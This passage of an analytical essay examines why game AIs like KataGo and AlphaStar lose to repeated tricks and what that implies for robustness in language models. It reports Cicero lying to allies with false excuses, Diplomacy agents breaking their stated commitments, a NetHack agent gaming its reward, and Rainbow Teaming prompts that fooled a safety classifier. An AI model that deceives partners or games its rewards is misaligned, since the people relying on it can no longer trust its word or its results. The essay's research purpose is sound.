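The iterated training of KataGo resembles AlphaStar's league in that exploiters and a main agent improve in turn. But each KataGo adversary started from the previous one, which may have kept their attacks similar, while DeepMind repeatedly reset its exploiters to their starting point. Resetting doesn't guarantee variety, since Tseng and colleagues trained two adversaries from an early adversary that did not yet use rings, and one discovered the gift attack while the other still arrived at rings. AlphaStar's main agents also faced many exploiters at once, and their training continued to draw on human play. The Go results are therefore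 direct evidence about repairing a self-play agent, but weaker evidence about league training.

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are at a disadvantage compared with KataGo because they act directly from their networks, without searching possible continuations. KataGo was easiest to beat when it played without search, and more search usually made it harder to exploit. A real-time agent cannot take an extra minute to reconsider when its first judgement is wrong.

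Fog of war and time pressure could help protect an agent from exploits. A Go adversary sees the whole board and can build its trap gradually, while a StarCraft II player has to guess where the enemy army is and act at the right moment. The attackers in Go could also query KataGo's network while planning their moves, which nobody outside DeepMind could do with AlphaStar. However, the Go expert's wins showed that a person who has learned an exploit doesn't need such access, and MaNa used a scout to get the timing right.

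Attackers have an advantage in larger games because more attacks are possible. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should be easy to defend, with few legal moves each turn and a program far stronger than any human. According to OpenAI's figures, each hero in Dota 2 has about four times as many possible actions as a Go player, and a game involves more than a hundred times as many decisions. Many of those decisions make little difference, so the count overstates the gap, but there are still more situations in which an agent could have a flaw.

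Unlike Go, Dota 2 also keeps changing. In 2018, it received an update about every two weeks. A new item or a faster hero can create a new weakness in a frozen agent, so its developers would have to repeat both tests of a repair after each major update.

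## What an exploit shows about an agent's robustness

When an agent beats professionals but repeatedly loses to one trick, some people say its high win rate didn't reflect how badly it plays in rare situations. Others say it never understood the game, or that its real failing is that it can't learn while it plays. These explanations suggest different remedies.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

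The argument from rare situations has three premises:

1. A win rate counts each situation in proportion to how often it comes up.
2. An agent can therefore play a rare situation very badly and still have an excellent win rate.
3. An opponent who knows about the situation can make it common.

If all three are true, a high win rate against ordinary opponents is weak evidence of how the agent will do against someone looking for a flaw. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) similarly treats robustness as doing well not only in familiar settings but also in new ones and against unfamiliar players.

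Suppose an agent loses whenever a certain situation arises and wins all its other games. The situation arises in 1% of games until an opponent learns to force it in 90%. The agent's win rate before and after is

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 99\%$$

$$0.10 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 0 = 10\%.$$

The agent plays exactly as it did before. Only its opponent has changed.

KataGo's weakness shows how much more often an agent can lose when an opponent exploits a flaw. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack, KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated that large rings of stones that are not already safe arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case turns up only every few years. Even if KataGo lost every such game, its score against an equal opponent would fall by less than one Elo point, which would be hard to detect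 in a rating. Yet an adversary that could deliberately create these rings won 97% of its games against KataGo.

How much a weakness matters depends on how often an opponent can force it. KataGo's weakness is easy to force because the program itself builds the ring that the exploit needs. In the method the essay describes, the player starts with a small group that barely survives inside KataGo's territory. Surrounding such a group is usually good play, so KataGo does it and forms the ring.

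A StarCraft II player has less control over the conditions an exploit needs. MaNa's raids worked only if AlphaStar's army was away, his transport reached the base, and the agent had no unit that could catch it. If each condition held independently in 80% of games, all three would hold in about 51%.

A failed attempt may also cost the opponent something. Suppose a player as strong as the agent always wins when the trick comes off but wins only 20% of games when it doesn't. If $f$ is the share of games in which it comes off, the trick is better than ordinary play when

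$$f + 0.2(1-f) > 0.5,$$

or when $f$ is above 37.5%. A much weaker player, who would normally win 1% of games, gains from the trick if it comes off more than 1% of the time, even if every failed attempt loses. Weak players can therefore profit from tricks that are too unreliable for strong ones.

One objection is that a rare weakness may be worth having. Dharna and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning favours strategies with a high average reward, while people often give more weight to the worst outcome. They describe Diplodocus, Meta AI's program for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk. When it played Germany, it built fleets early and left its border with France weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, said this was extremely effective because most French players did not see a naval Germany as a threat and did not attack. He suspected that experienced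 players could improve their average results by copying such gambles, but he disliked the thought of losing a game he would otherwise do well in.

The objection shows that a weakness is not always a mistake in training. But the gamble works only while French players don't attack across the border, and a French player who has seen the opening before has good reason to attack. Whether an agent should accept such a weakness depends on whether its opponents can learn about it.

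Another objection is that opponents may search for a weakness and find none. During the 2017 match against the poker program Libratus, its developers gave the professionals a daily log of every hand the program had held, and the professionals still lost. This is good evidence that Libratus had no weakness that strong players could easily find and use during the match. It doesn't refute the argument, because the evidence comes from a test against informed opponents, and an ordinary win rate doesn't include such a test.

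### Does the agent understand the game?

The essay on KataGo discusses two basic concepts in Go: liberties (the empty points next to a group of stones) and the difference between groups that will survive and groups that will not. Its author had been certain that strong programs would learn these concepts robustly, but concluded that KataGo had learned something similar that worked in training but failed under attack.

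This argument also has three premises: the trick depends on a basic concept, a player who understands the concept uses it wherever it plainly applies, and the agent fails to use it where even a beginner would. In a related argument about StarCraft II, Escapist columnist Shamus Young said that guessing what an opponent is hiding probably requires a theory of mind, meaning a working idea of what others know and intend, and that neural networks were nowhere near having one.

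Wu's account of KataGo's error is the best support for the argument. In KataGo's type of network, each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone. For example, a stone with one liberty that receives a total of three from the east would pass on four. This works if the group is a line or has branches. In a ring, the total comes back to where it started, and the network may count the same liberties again. A beginner who counts each empty point once would not make this mistake. In a hypothetical case, a ring with six liberties could register as having 18 after three circuits, so it would look safe even though the opponent needed only six moves to capture it.

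Wu tested the idea by editing positions. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared. He was more than 70% confident that his explanation was broadly right. It can't fully explain the weakness in Go programs in general, because the later program with a vision transformer was also vulnerable. If Wu is right about KataGo, the network learned a shortcut that was correct for the shapes it usually encountered, rather than a general way to count liberties.

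One reply is that human experts have blind spots too. Go players used to learn that a move called the shoulder hit belonged on the third or fourth line from the edge. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played one on the fifth line against Lee Sedol, and the move turned out to be brilliant. Nobody concludes from this that professionals did not understand Go.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because missing an idea that no one has had is different from missing a danger that an amateur can see. Experts sometimes make beginners' mistakes, but these are normally one-off errors, such as a chess grandmaster missing a checkmate in one move.

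It may also be unfair to compare people with programs that researchers have searched so thoroughly for weaknesses. In the discussion of the essay, one commenter imagined querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to train an opponent against him. With no memory of earlier games, the simulated Carlsen might have absurd weaknesses too. Nobody can run this test, so the thought experiment is a reason to doubt that humans are much more robust, but not evidence that they are equally exploitable.

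The more serious problem is the premise that a player either understands a concept or doesn't. KataGo appears to handle liberties well in groups that form lines or branches. Wu also expected it to have no trouble with small rings around a single empty point, which are very common and need only a few layers to recognise. KataGo miscounts liberties in large rings, but recovers when a player breaks the ring. Describing this specific error is more useful than saying "KataGo does not understand Go", because it lets us predict where the program will fail.

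Understanding can therefore be a matter of degree and can vary between situations. The essay's author thought KataGo might nearly have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that further training could remove, or might have a "huge field of miscalibrations". New attacks kept working after the later repairs, which suggests there were more than one or two bugs. But the repairs also made some attacks harder, so KataGo's grasp of the game improved without becoming reliable.

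The evidence is much weaker for AlphaStar because one agent controlled its stalkers on three fronts and MaNa exploited a different one with his raids. The two games therefore don't show that either agent could divide its army in some situations but not in others.

The essay's author also counted KataGo's flaw as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. However, other Go programs share the flaw, so they seem to have learned concepts similar to KataGo's but different from the ones people use. Since all these programs learned in much the same way, the shared flaw is weak evidence about learners in general.

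### Falling for the same trick every time

Young thought AlphaStar's main problem was that it could not learn during play. He compared it with a bot in the 1999 shooting game Unreal Tournament. On the highest difficulty, the bot repeatedly killed him in the open. He then found a narrow passage and fired rockets into it whenever he heard the far door open. The bot kept running into the rockets and never took the longer route behind him.

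He argues that every player has weaknesses, but a person who loses to a trick changes their play, while a frozen agent does not. Over 100 games, a human who falls for a trick twice loses two games to it, and an agent that falls for it every time loses all 100. In a two-game match, both would lose twice. Adaptation therefore matters most when many people can play the same agent over a long period.

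Dharna and colleagues give an example of people adapting to an agent's trick. Cicero, Meta AI's program for the full version of Diplomacy, negotiated in ordinary language. When it was about to act against an ally, it often stopped replying, and afterwards apologised for not seeing the ally's message in time. According to Zijlstra, this worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used the excuse several times with the same player.

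A frozen policy need not fall for the same trick repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. When the game is repeated, a player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Against an opponent that always defects, tit-for-tat scores lower than its opponent only in the first round, although its rule never changes. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that language models writing programs for the repeated game soon settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which were hard to exploit.

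A policy with an exploitability of 0 also doesn't need to learn to be safe from exploits. An agent loses repeatedly because it has a weakness and can't adapt, so Young's argument goes too far if its claim is that the inability to adapt is the only failing. The argument is still practical for StarCraft II, because nobody knows how to train an agent without weaknesses.

### Memory and agents that reason in language

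AlphaStar had memory within each game, but its army still turned back repeatedly. A language model might do better because it can read a record of earlier rounds and reason about what the opponent is doing.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) provides some evidence for this. In each game, a language model played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against one of five fixed strategies. It could see the payoffs and the last ten rounds but was not told the opponent's strategy. After each sentence of its reasoning, the researchers estimated which type of opponent the model favoured and how likely it was to defect. In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the model identified this strategy while reasoning in round 14, and its probability of defecting then rose sharply.

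Here the model was learning to exploit an opponent rather than escape a trick, but both require it to recognise a pattern and respond. The ten-round record limits which patterns it can recognise. If an opponent used a trick only once every 11 rounds, the model would have no record of the previous use each time the trick came up.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change their behaviour after seeing the results. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of several games. In each round, each agent made a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted. The agents also rated how much they trusted one another, and these ratings went into their plans for the next round.

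In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts everyone to order the expensive meal. When all five agents were Claude Opus 4.6, they broke every announcement in the first round, only 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 agents, which had the same kind of memory, broke 90–100% of theirs in every round. Shi and colleagues caution that Claude's rapid change might reflect sensitivity to the prompt rather than strategic learning.

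In groups of different models, some treated announcements as commitments and others did not. This produced payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, so memory evidently did not close them. However, nobody had designed a trick against the losing models, and a lasting gap in average payoffs doesn't prove that a model made the same mistake every time.

The programs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* provide a closer test, since some agents explicitly aimed to exploit others. These agents only moderately reduced the payoffs of agents with cooperative aims. Together, these studies suggest that language models can sometimes use a record of past play to protect themselves, but that having the record does not ensure they will.

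Tests against StarCraft II's built-in opponents provide much weaker evidence of robustness. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) tested EpicStar, an agent that combines a language model with a memory, against these opponents. They vary in difficulty and style of attack, but they don't search for a flaw and exploit it repeatedly the way MaNa did.

In other systems, the agent adapts only when a person intervenes. The language model in Ma and colleagues' *Adaptive Command* revises its strategy only when the human player gives it a new instruction. *TacticCraft* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) freezes the network of the agent DI-star and attaches small trainable modules that make it more or less aggressive or change its preferred technology. A person who noticed a repeated raid might use such controls to change the agent's tactics, but the agent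 itself would not have detected the trick.

An agent that learns between games can still be exploited, because an opponent can take advantage of the learning itself. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models to play simple repeated games. One model, the learner, updated its weights after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five of these 20-round games, using its total reward from all five, so it could learn to influence what the learner would do later.

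Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper instead steered its opponent into exploitable play, and did the same in two other games. One was matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The matching pennies result is the most relevant to StarCraft II because both games are zero-sum.

A StarCraft II player could try something similar by raiding an agent's base in game after game until it learned to keep half its army at home, and then attacking the other half. The games in the experiment were far simpler than StarCraft II, and the learner treated its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. The result shows that learning can create a new weakness, but not how serious that weakness would be in a stronger agent. An agent that learned more slowly might be harder to mislead, but it would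 also keep falling for an ordinary trick for longer.

### How far the lesson carries beyond games

Dharna and colleagues argue that the failures in their collection persist in foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. They think these models can even "supercharge" the failures. Most of their examples are systems that game a reward, as SMAC's agents did, rather than lose to an opponent, so the examples are more direct evidence about reward hacking than about exploits.

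In one example, an agent played the dungeon game NetHack with rewards based on a language model's judgement of progress. Its task was to find a character called the Oracle several levels down, and it succeeded 40% of the time. The researchers then saw that it stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate, so monsters changed appearance at random. When a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the environment counted the task as complete. Earlier methods had not found this loophole, and the researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had made the search more powerful.

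A closer parallel to an exploit comes from Rainbow Teaming, which searches for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. Samvelyan, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the first version used a classifier to judge the answers. The search found prompts that led the classifier to label safe answers as unsafe. Like a frozen game agent, the classifier stayed fixed while a search looked for inputs it handled badly. The developers replaced it with a judge that compared answers and was harder to fool.

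Samvelyan's thesis applies the same general approach to football agents and language models, searching for a varied set of situations or prompts that cause failures. He reports that Rainbow Teaming helped Meta test and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models. This is good evidence that the search methods also work outside games, but not that the weaknesses are equally common or serious there.

Dharna and colleagues also argue that retraining a model after each new exploit cannot reliably protect it from unforeseen ones, and that developers may need automated defences that keep adapting. The attempts to repair KataGo support this for Go. Dharna and colleagues draw on separate cases, so their evidence can't show how often repairs fail in other systems.

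One reason for caution is that games allow almost unlimited retries, since they take little compute to simulate and often run faster than real time. Physical systems may not allow as many. In another example, a learned controller for a fusion reactor kept the plasma stable with magnetic coils meant for a different purpose. This strained the machine, and the physicists asked the researchers not to do it again because they feared it would break. Prompts to a language model are more like games in this respect, since an attacker may be able to try thousands of them.

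In a game, everyone also knows from the rules which moves are possible and who has won. Outside games, an attacker may not know how a system works, and people may disagree about whether it has failed. This makes some attacks harder to plan, but it also prevents designers from listing everything that might go wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment that used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal. The search instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers.

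An opponent in a competitive game aims only to win, while most people who use an AI system are not trying to make it fail, so an exploit that always works in a match may rarely occur in ordinary use. But a system can do badly without a hostile opponent, as some models did when Shi and colleagues put different models in the same game. The results depended on the game and on which models were playing, so the researchers recommend testing the actual combination of models before deploying it.
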